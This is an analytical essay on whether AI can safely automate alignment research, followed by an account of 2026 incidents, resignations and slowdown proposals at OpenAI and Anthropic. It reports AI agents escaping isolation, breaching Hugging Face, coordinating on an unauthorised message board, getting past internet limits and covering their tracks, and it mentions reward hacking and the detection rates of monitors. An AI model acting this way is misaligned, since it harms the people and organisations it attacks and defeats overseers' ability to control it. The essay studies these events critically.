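Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned that, even if the AI isn't scheming, people could check its research, find it convincing, and wrongly conclude that the next system is safe.

This is most likely on hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgment is systematically flawed. Identifying pictures of buses meets only the first condition. It is difficult to write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses very reliably. They are much worse at judging research. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until new experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity changed their minds. Physics could recover from that mistake, but a company that wrongly concludes an AI system is safe may deploy a dangerous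 system before anyone discovers the error.

Two tasks of this kind are particularly hard to avoid. The first is judging how much can be learned from substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, because researchers can't put an advanced AI in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does. The second is combining many uncertain findings into one estimate of the danger.

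Human researchers also make mistakes on such tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. AI systems may also make errors that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might put "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test to the model taking it. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may feel pressure to hurry.

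Anthropic's figures for August 2026 show how little of its AI agents' work people can examine. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. One automated system checks every action before it is taken. Another flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, which is probably easier to spot than a subtle flaw in an argument.

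Leike expects people to understand the work of a human-level AI researcher because alignment research is their own field. That seems right for a single paper. But in 2023 he had told Filan that nobody could look at all the work of what might be millions of virtual researchers, and that people giving feedback on it would miss many important bugs.

Small error rates add up. Suppose that a safety assessment relies on twenty research results, each with an independent 2% chance of containing a hidden error. The chance that all twenty are sound is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance that at least one is wrong. Checking every result twice reduces this risk, but how much depends on whether the checks are independent. If they are, and each misses 2% of errors, together they miss 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, which is four errors in 10,000. But if two models with the same blind spot do the checking,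 the second may miss exactly what the first missed, in which case they would still miss 2%, or 200 errors in 10,000.

Shared assumptions can make a set of results look like stronger evidence than it is, even when each result is individually correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper, taken alone, would double the odds against it. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all repeat the same piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance is still 33%.

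A commenter on Leike's 2026 post argued that human science can be trustworthy even if not every scientist has good judgment, because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Copies of one model are much less able to do this. Leike had suggested having models replicate the most interesting results many times, which protects against chance results but not against a mistake that every copy makes. Another company's model should help if it has different blind spots, though Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly the same faults in GPT-5.6 Sol as in Claude.

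The most promising response is to make research depend less on unaided judgment. Leike lists areas of alignment where researchers have learned to measure progress, including weak-to-strong generalization. He also says his colleagues spend only a very small fraction of their time on decisions that require research taste. Those decisions may matter more than the time spent on them suggests, since they include deciding what to measure.

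Carlsmith would also begin with the work that is easiest to check. Much alignment research tests ideas by experiment, as ordinary science does, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, such as work on threats that nobody can test yet, where people can only think and argue and have a poor record of reaching agreement. He proposes using the automated experimental research to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other specialties can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.

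Bowkis and colleagues want similar experiments, so they and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how far those experiments will get. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that current kinds of experimental work can produce a trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues think that deciding what an experiment shows about a more advanced system is itself hard to supervise. Carlsmith partly agrees, saying that someone must still combine the evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. For now, the record supports the more pessimistic view. Leike reported that Anthropic had made little progress on hard tasks that lack clear criteria, despite concentrating its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025.

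### Capability research speeds up too

Automation that helps alignment research will also help companies make AI more capable. Carlsmith thinks capability research is easier to evaluate because it has many clear numerical targets, such as how well a model predicts text. Mistakes there also tend to do less harm. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety argument. A reader on the forum LessWrong responded to *Can we safely automate alignment research* by suggesting that capability research may be inherently easier to automate, in which case no amount of effort could remove the risk.

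Leike gave Filan two reasons to think that alignment could keep up. Companies usually need a few months to train a large new model, and can use the existing one for alignment in the meantime. He also thought alignment would gain more from automation because fewer people work on it. Whether it would depends on how companies divide the new labour. If a company has 1,000 capability researchers and 50 alignment researchers, the ratio is 20 to 1. Adding the equivalent of 5,000 researchers to each group would lower it to about 1.2 to 1. If automation instead makes everyone ten times as productive, the ratio stays the same.

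In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, which it calls the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, according to Mint, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Anthropic found no area at level 5.

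Anthropic produced these figures itself. It drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels, so Claude could be overrating its own contribution. The figures should become easier to trust if Anthropic lets outside evaluators monitor its key measures, which it plans to do, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026).

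The index estimates who does the work, not how fast AI improves. If the 26% were a share of working time, and AI had made that work instantaneous without affecting the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). The index therefore can't be used to determine whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, a threshold in the company's scaling policy. Neither can public benchmarks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), so outsiders depend on what companies disclose.

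The reported 26% covers AI research as a whole, with no separate figure for safety research. Anthropic did disclose that, in one week of July, about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. In the part of that research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Even there, other work received about seven times as much computing power as safety. Anthropic cautioned that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model. Carlsmith says much the same about alignment experiments. But this defence gets weaker as a company delegates more, because once copies of an AI system do most of the research, computing power also determines how many researchers alignment has.

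### How much risk to accept

Experiments could settle much of this dispute. Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss planted errors, whether different models share blind spots, and whether automation speeds up alignment research as much as it does capability research. They can't test a system more capable than any that exists, so some uncertainty will remain.

People also disagree about how much remaining risk is acceptable. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt, who writes for the safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Two people who accept that estimate could still disagree about whether anyone may go ahead at 7%, who should decide, and how many years of delay a further reduction would be worth,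 and better evidence about AI agents would not settle these questions.

Carlsmith anticipated the concern behind the licence test. He admits that the prospect of AI doing the safety work could give companies cover for dangerous development and make people complacent. He replies that people should judge the idea separately from its misuse, and that anyone who proposes to pass the problem to AI needs a detailed account of how to do so responsibly. He doesn't think safety researchers should hold back much for fear of speeding up AI. But he considers slowing capability research extremely important, even if automating alignment research succeeds.

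OpenAI cites help with alignment as one reason to build an automated AI researcher by 2028, so it is not just planning to make good use of AI that will exist anyway. Its position is closer to failing the licence test than Carlsmith's is, although OpenAI also says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace. A developer could pass the test by building a more capable model only after people had shown they could reliably check the AI research its safety case relies on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not committed to such a rule.

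## Incidents and resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff did not work out what the agents were doing in time to stop them. The incident is relevant to the argument about delegating research to AI, much of which concerns whether people can keep track of what large numbers of agents do. Over the next few months, several people who had left OpenAI or Anthropic explained publicly why they no longer trusted the companies to handle the risks.

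### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

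OpenAI had been evaluating the cybersecurity abilities of several models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol and was running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour and found that more than 1,000 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The Western Journal also covered these figures in *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*.

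The agents were seeking information they needed for a task, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, and they seem to have had no further aim. OpenAI first treated the breach mainly as a security problem. It later concluded, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the agents had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This resembles the reward hacking that Wen and colleagues saw in their automated researchers, although those agents exploited a scoring system inside the experiment, while the agents in this incident attacked another company.

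OpenAI also failed as an organisation. CyberScoop (2026) reported that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the breach. Staff missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some employees apparently knew about the message board but did not tell the executives responsible for security. OpenAI accepted that, with hindsight, it could have responded earlier.

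OpenAI also wrote that the safeguards on its public models would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, and that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, and OpenAI made them when it already knew what to look for. If they are right, OpenAI guarded its public models more carefully than an internal prototype, and the breach happened partly because it didn't use methods it already had. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an outside analysis, also pointed to significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

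On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some dating back to April, the news agency Anadolu reported. The immediate mistake was human, since a properly configured test would have kept the models away from real targets. AFP's report *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, published in The Standard, mentions further incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies already had alignment teams and written safety policies, which were not enough to prevent such failures.

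### Pauses in training and a shelved release

In August, Altman disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its coming flagship model, Astra, for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run until it had new safeguards. He said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". In remarks quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Altman called it "a good time to slow down" and said OpenAI had shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring. Leike's team had lacked computing power in 2024, but Altman's general statement is no easier to check than the 20% pledge was.

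OpenAI restarted the larger run on 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as testing them and running them with tools, until it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. On 1 October, the cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after gaining unauthorised access to such sites.

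It is unclear whether the September pause has ended. In November, OpenAI arranged for outsiders to assess its safeguards during training, so it was either training again or preparing to.

Anthropic also slowed down. At the end of August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. According to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), it later delayed the initial training of its next frontier model and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. No rule required these steps, because Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to pause that February.

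The pauses are better evidence on the alternatives test than anything the two companies had written, because both lost time in a close race by stopping. They show that building later was a real option. However, OpenAI paused after failures, and it decided for itself how long to pause. Neither company has shown that it would stop because of a worrying test result alone, before any harm.

The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that. OpenAI cancelled it because the model was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions, according to the AFP report. The company instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of another model, at a fifth of Astra's price. OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a planned launch, but this was an easier case than most. A model that ignores instructions makes a poor product, so the company also had some commercial reason to be cautious. In Krueger's "ditch of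 danger", the hard decision comes later, when a model is useful enough to sell but still not trustworthy.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI has also put forward a proposal called "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". Developers have mostly discussed safety cases for systems they are about to release, but the model behind the Hugging Face breach was never going to be released, so a pre-release review would have come too late or not at all. Safety cases for training and internal testing would cover the period in which the breach happened.

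On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said that their first assessments would concentrate on models during training and internal use, "complementing our safety cases". thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the details. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company assessing four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

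- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, people could detect that reasoning.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a model has made five attempts at subversion and the monitors independently catch each one with a probability of 90%. They would miss all five with a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence. If less of the model's reasoning is visible and the monitors catch only 20% of attempts, they would miss all five with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the same record would be very weak evidence. A dispute at OpenAI over whether people would still be able to read its models' reasoning therefore mattered a great deal for any safety case.

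Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing anything it learned only from talking to employees, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to give one. Mowshowitz considers the four assessors good choices but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic, which had offered evaluators the same access as employees.

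These measures are an improvement on a company checking itself. They give outsiders a way to show that a safety case is weak, but the right to publish unfavorable findings doesn't let them halt a training run. A safety case limits a developer only if the developer must stop when the case fails. OpenAI would do better on the alternatives test if it said in advance who decides that a case has failed and what happens to the model then.

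### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of research on the initial training of language models there and at OpenAI. He explained his decision in a post that Revkin (2026) reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

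He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first despite the risk. He thought a private company had no right to take that gamble, and that anyone who tries to "speedrun alignment" should first be extraordinarily confident that no better course is available.

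This complaint is behind the alternatives test, and it has little to do with the quality of the research. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake. He wanted companies to agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He was optimistic about coordination, partly because incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made such agreements more likely.

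Coxon's forecasts are easier to dispute. According to NDTV's opinion piece *The Insider's Warning*, he told the Wall Street Journal that "things could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. The piece notes that plenty of respected researchers disagree about the timing. Coxon's experience of training models does not make him reliable at forecasting when they will escape control. But his objection to a private company taking the gamble would still apply even if the danger were ten years away.

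Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and that people at the company really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. In the same reply, which Stanciuc quotes, he said the company was doing what it could but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

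Some headlines implied that Hubinger agreed with more than he did. He confirmed that the fear was sincere and the problem unsolved, but he did not say that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and he stayed at the company. The 10% estimate was his own, although Financial Express attributed it to Anthropic.

Even so, his reply is unusually informative about the licence test. A solutionist company would be building now because it was confident of learning how to align superintelligence in time. The head of Anthropic's alignment science publicly expressed no such confidence. If Anthropic still makes the cautious assumption in "Core Views" that it might be in the pessimistic scenario, the lack of a plan is a strong reason to prepare to stop. According to Coxon, Anthropic keeps going because it believes a worse company would take its place.

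### Robinson on trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October, after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. He explained his reasons in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". His central argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, which it calls iterative deployment, but that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable.

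Total harm could rise even if failures became less frequent. If each year OpenAI's fixes halved the number of failures, but more capable systems made the average failure four times as harmful, total harm would double every year.

Robinson asked for two changes. First, he wanted AI companies to use the safety expertise of other fields. He wanted them to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human error does not lead to disaster. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Second, he wanted "new science" to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching. He wanted this before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's.

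Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* points out that aircraft became safe partly through accidents, and Patel cited aircraft in his conversation with Sutskever to argue for learning from release. But aviation also learned to design systems in which one broken part or one mistake rarely kills anyone. An AI company could adopt that practice now, without waiting for accidents of its own. It might have helped with the July breach, because there were warning signs and more than one person could have acted on them.

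Redundancy works best against failures that engineers understand. Robinson recognised that alignment was different. In a podcast interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, he called it a science problem rather than an engineering problem and said "we don't know how". If he is right, no company can rely on having the answer by a chosen date, however many chips or agents it assigns to the work. Mowshowitz thought Robinson's proposals were a clear improvement but still not enough for superintelligence.

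People who had worked with Robinson took him seriously. Joshua Achiam, who was still at OpenAI, called the core of his critique "substantial and correct" and said the practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer sufficient. Miles Brundage said he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thought companies should learn from experience what they could not learn otherwise, but he objected to releasing systems with known flaws when the only benefit was an earlier launch. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" defended the policy as a massive success. He argued that if AI had now become too dangerous to scale much further, the company had learned this through iterative deployment.

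Roon's defence is fair for problems that people discover through use and can then correct, but it doesn't fit the July incident very well. The prototype had no customers for OpenAI to learn from, and the behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's own research environment two months earlier. Brundage's distinction explains this case better, because someone has to act on what experience has already shown.

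OpenAI did not accept that it was being careless. In a statement reported by The Indian Express, a spokesperson said the company made sure its models did not "become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI also said it was working more with external evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. Its recent pauses support the claim about slowing down, but the breach is hard to reconcile with the claim about capability, because OpenAI had built a model that it did not manage or secure.

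Among the people who left, Robinson comes closest to accusing a company of solutionism. He wrote that OpenAI's approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". This describes a belief about solutions, not only a shortage of money or staff, and Robinson helped to write the company's safety policy. His account counts against OpenAI on the licence test, but it describes a general attitude. A specific decision that managers justified by that optimism would be stronger evidence. People who were not optimistic might also behave in much the same way if they had to work fast. Robinson said that he should have stayed and fought for change but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast.

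### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential 2025 paper on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the breach.

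All three had concerns about new designs that might make less of a model's reasoning visible. OpenAI had recently changed its models so that they can think for longer before writing each piece of their reasoning, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. This seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave people with less reasoning to read. A monitoring system that reads this reasoning is central to OpenAI's response to the breach. If the new design makes the reasoning harder to follow, OpenAI has weakened one of its main remedies.

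Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what followed. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's leak investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, examined the researchers' phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. A week later, the company fired all three researchers.

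The three say that OpenAI gave them different reasons and put nothing in writing. Korbak said managers objected to how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. They told Balesni that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. They told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove it, and that she had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

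OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), its research leaders wrote that they had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They said the firings were unrelated to raising concerns, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for doing so. A spokeswoman later said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but also had other reasons for the firings. She also said it did not object to Wang's access to the email account in itself, which leaves it unclear what OpenAI believes Wang did wrong.

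Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the public evidence whether the researchers were fired for leaking or in retaliation. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs, and it may have legal reasons for withholding details about former staff. Disappearing messages make it harder to prove or disprove a leak. But OpenAI's reassurance is weak evidence, because a company that had retaliated would have good reason to deny it. Mowshowitz considers both possibilities in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) and observes that most outside commentators believed the researchers.

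The effect on the remaining staff is less disputed. In their open letter, covered in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that OpenAI's communication about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to bring in outside auditors as promised, keep its models' reasoning readable, support open discussion with other safety researchers and set clear rules for working with outside organisations. OpenAI told its staff that it "strongly agreed" with these recommendations. Clear rules would help whichever side is right, since employees who don't know what they may tell an auditor will probably say less. That could undermine the November agreements, under which Apollo depends partly on conversations with staff.

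The dismissals also added to the high turnover among people responsible for safety at OpenAI. Its safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had left earlier. In early 2026, the company had disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team promoted the company's mission, so disbanding it is weak evidence about technical research. Frequent changes make it more likely that a warning reaches someone who is new to the job or lacks the standing to act on it, as Leike's team found after Sutskever lost his influence.

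### Zarkesh on the need to stay ahead

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He left in about August 2026 and published his letter on 26 November. He believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cares immensely about the world, but he objects to what the company's belief in its own good intentions leads it to do.

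If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead looks like a moral duty, and compromising on safety to do so becomes easier. Zarkesh thinks this reasoning explains how the company's strategy changed. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. As examples of safety policies that gave way to competition, he cites the end of the unilateral pause commitment and Anthropic's reversal of a decision to stop offering "zero data retention", which lets a business have the company keep none of its data.

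He also describes an incentive to think badly of competitors. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying it doesn't trust others to lead, so judging OpenAI more charitably would make its own acceleration harder to defend. Zarkesh wrote that the same applies to individual employees, who would find it painful to discover that their work had done harm. He said he had not recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

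This explains well how intelligent people could keep believing something mistaken, but it doesn't show that the belief is mistaken. Anthropic may have an incentive to distrust OpenAI and also be right to do so. The letter also offers no way to measure his larger claim, that Anthropic has made the world worse by accelerating the race. He concedes that the company has set important precedents for safety and transparency, and gives it a great deal of credit for its recent sacrifices.

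Mowshowitz, an outside observer, thinks that Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture, with visible results, and that OpenAI has deeper problems. But he has also met Anthropic staff who expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their competitors. If this kind of confidence in technical competence became common there, the charge of solutionism would fit Anthropic better than Hubinger's reply suggests.

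### The complaints under the four tests

The people who left, or whom OpenAI dismissed, made four rather different complaints:

| Who | Main complaint | What they want | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Both companies are racing to superintelligence without ruling out better courses | Agreements to slow down, perhaps a temporary ban on capability gains | Alternatives |
| Robinson | OpenAI relies on solving problems as they arise | Practices from hazardous industries, and new alignment science before much stronger systems | Licence and institution |
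| Balesni, Korbak and Wang | OpenAI may be losing the ability to monitor its models and discouraging work with outsiders | Readable reasoning, outside auditors and clear rules for staff | Institution |
| Zarkesh | Anthropic's belief that it must lead excuses compromises | More trust in competitors and a shared way to slow down | Alternatives |

None of those who left mainly objects to treating alignment as a technical problem. Robinson thinks the technical problem is harder than the companies admit, and the three researchers wanted to protect a technical method. Critics like Lazar and Nelson, by contrast, thought the technical agenda itself was too narrow. This limits what the testimony can show, because people who chose to work on frontier AI are unlikely to doubt that its problems have technical answers. Their accounts also have the usual weakness of testimony from former employees, although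 OpenAI's own report of the breach supports much of what they allege about monitoring and organisation.

Zarkesh also wants Anthropic to think better of OpenAI, while Robinson and the three researchers give reasons to trust OpenAI less. Both views could be right if companies could check one another without relying on good opinions of each other. METR's access to Anthropic could become part of such a system. Anthropic has offered METR's staff "employee-like access" and said its employees should share information with them, except in categories such as model designs. OpenAI ran a trial with METR and Redwood in the autumn, after which METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

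## The companies' own proposals to slow down

Coxon and Zarkesh left Anthropic wanting AI companies to agree to slow down. By then, some of those companies' leaders were asking for much the same. During 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed international coordination, outside inspection and, in Anthropic's case, a law allowing the authorities to block a training run. These proposals are the best evidence against the charge of solutionism because they are not technical fixes. The strength of that evidence depends on whom the proposals would bind, who could check compliance, and what the companies would do with the extra time.

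### The staff letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). The letter had 1,324 signatures when the programmer Simon Willison described it on his blog. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, a company whose founding statement had not mentioned governance.

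The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supported the request but read it as preparation for later coordination, not a call to change the pace now. The signatures commit the individuals who signed, not their employers.

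Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains in its headline why the signers turned to governments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, though both would prefer 3. A promise to slow down, with no inspection or penalty, would not change these incentives. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would, if it applied to every company that raced. If inspectors caught only half of them, the penalty would have to exceed 2.

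### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

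1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

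Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considered current models much more informative. He believed "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

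This is a good argument about experiments, but it leaves out what institutions could have done with the time. Anthropic complained in February that governments had moved slowly on AI safety. Three more years would have helped governments write laws and train inspectors, even if researchers had learned nothing from the models of 2023. Amodei does list public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down today.

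Altman replied on X that he agreed and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI never meant to release the prototype.

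OpenAI had already moved in this direction. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that Pachocki wrote on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In a policy statement the same month, OpenAI said that technical work inside individual laboratories "will not be enough" and asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. A solutionist would say nearly the opposite. But The Rundown AI pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework allows adjustments if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Until shared standards exist, OpenAI can therefore depart from its own in that situation.

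### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic put the first step into practice in October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require cuts in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what was cut. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so METR seems to have got better terms than Anthropic first wanted to give.

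Other evaluators have much less freedom. The nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier whose members will get more information than SecureBio and be able to publish without approval. Anthropic requires evaluators to be financially independent and hold no shares in the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it still chooses them.

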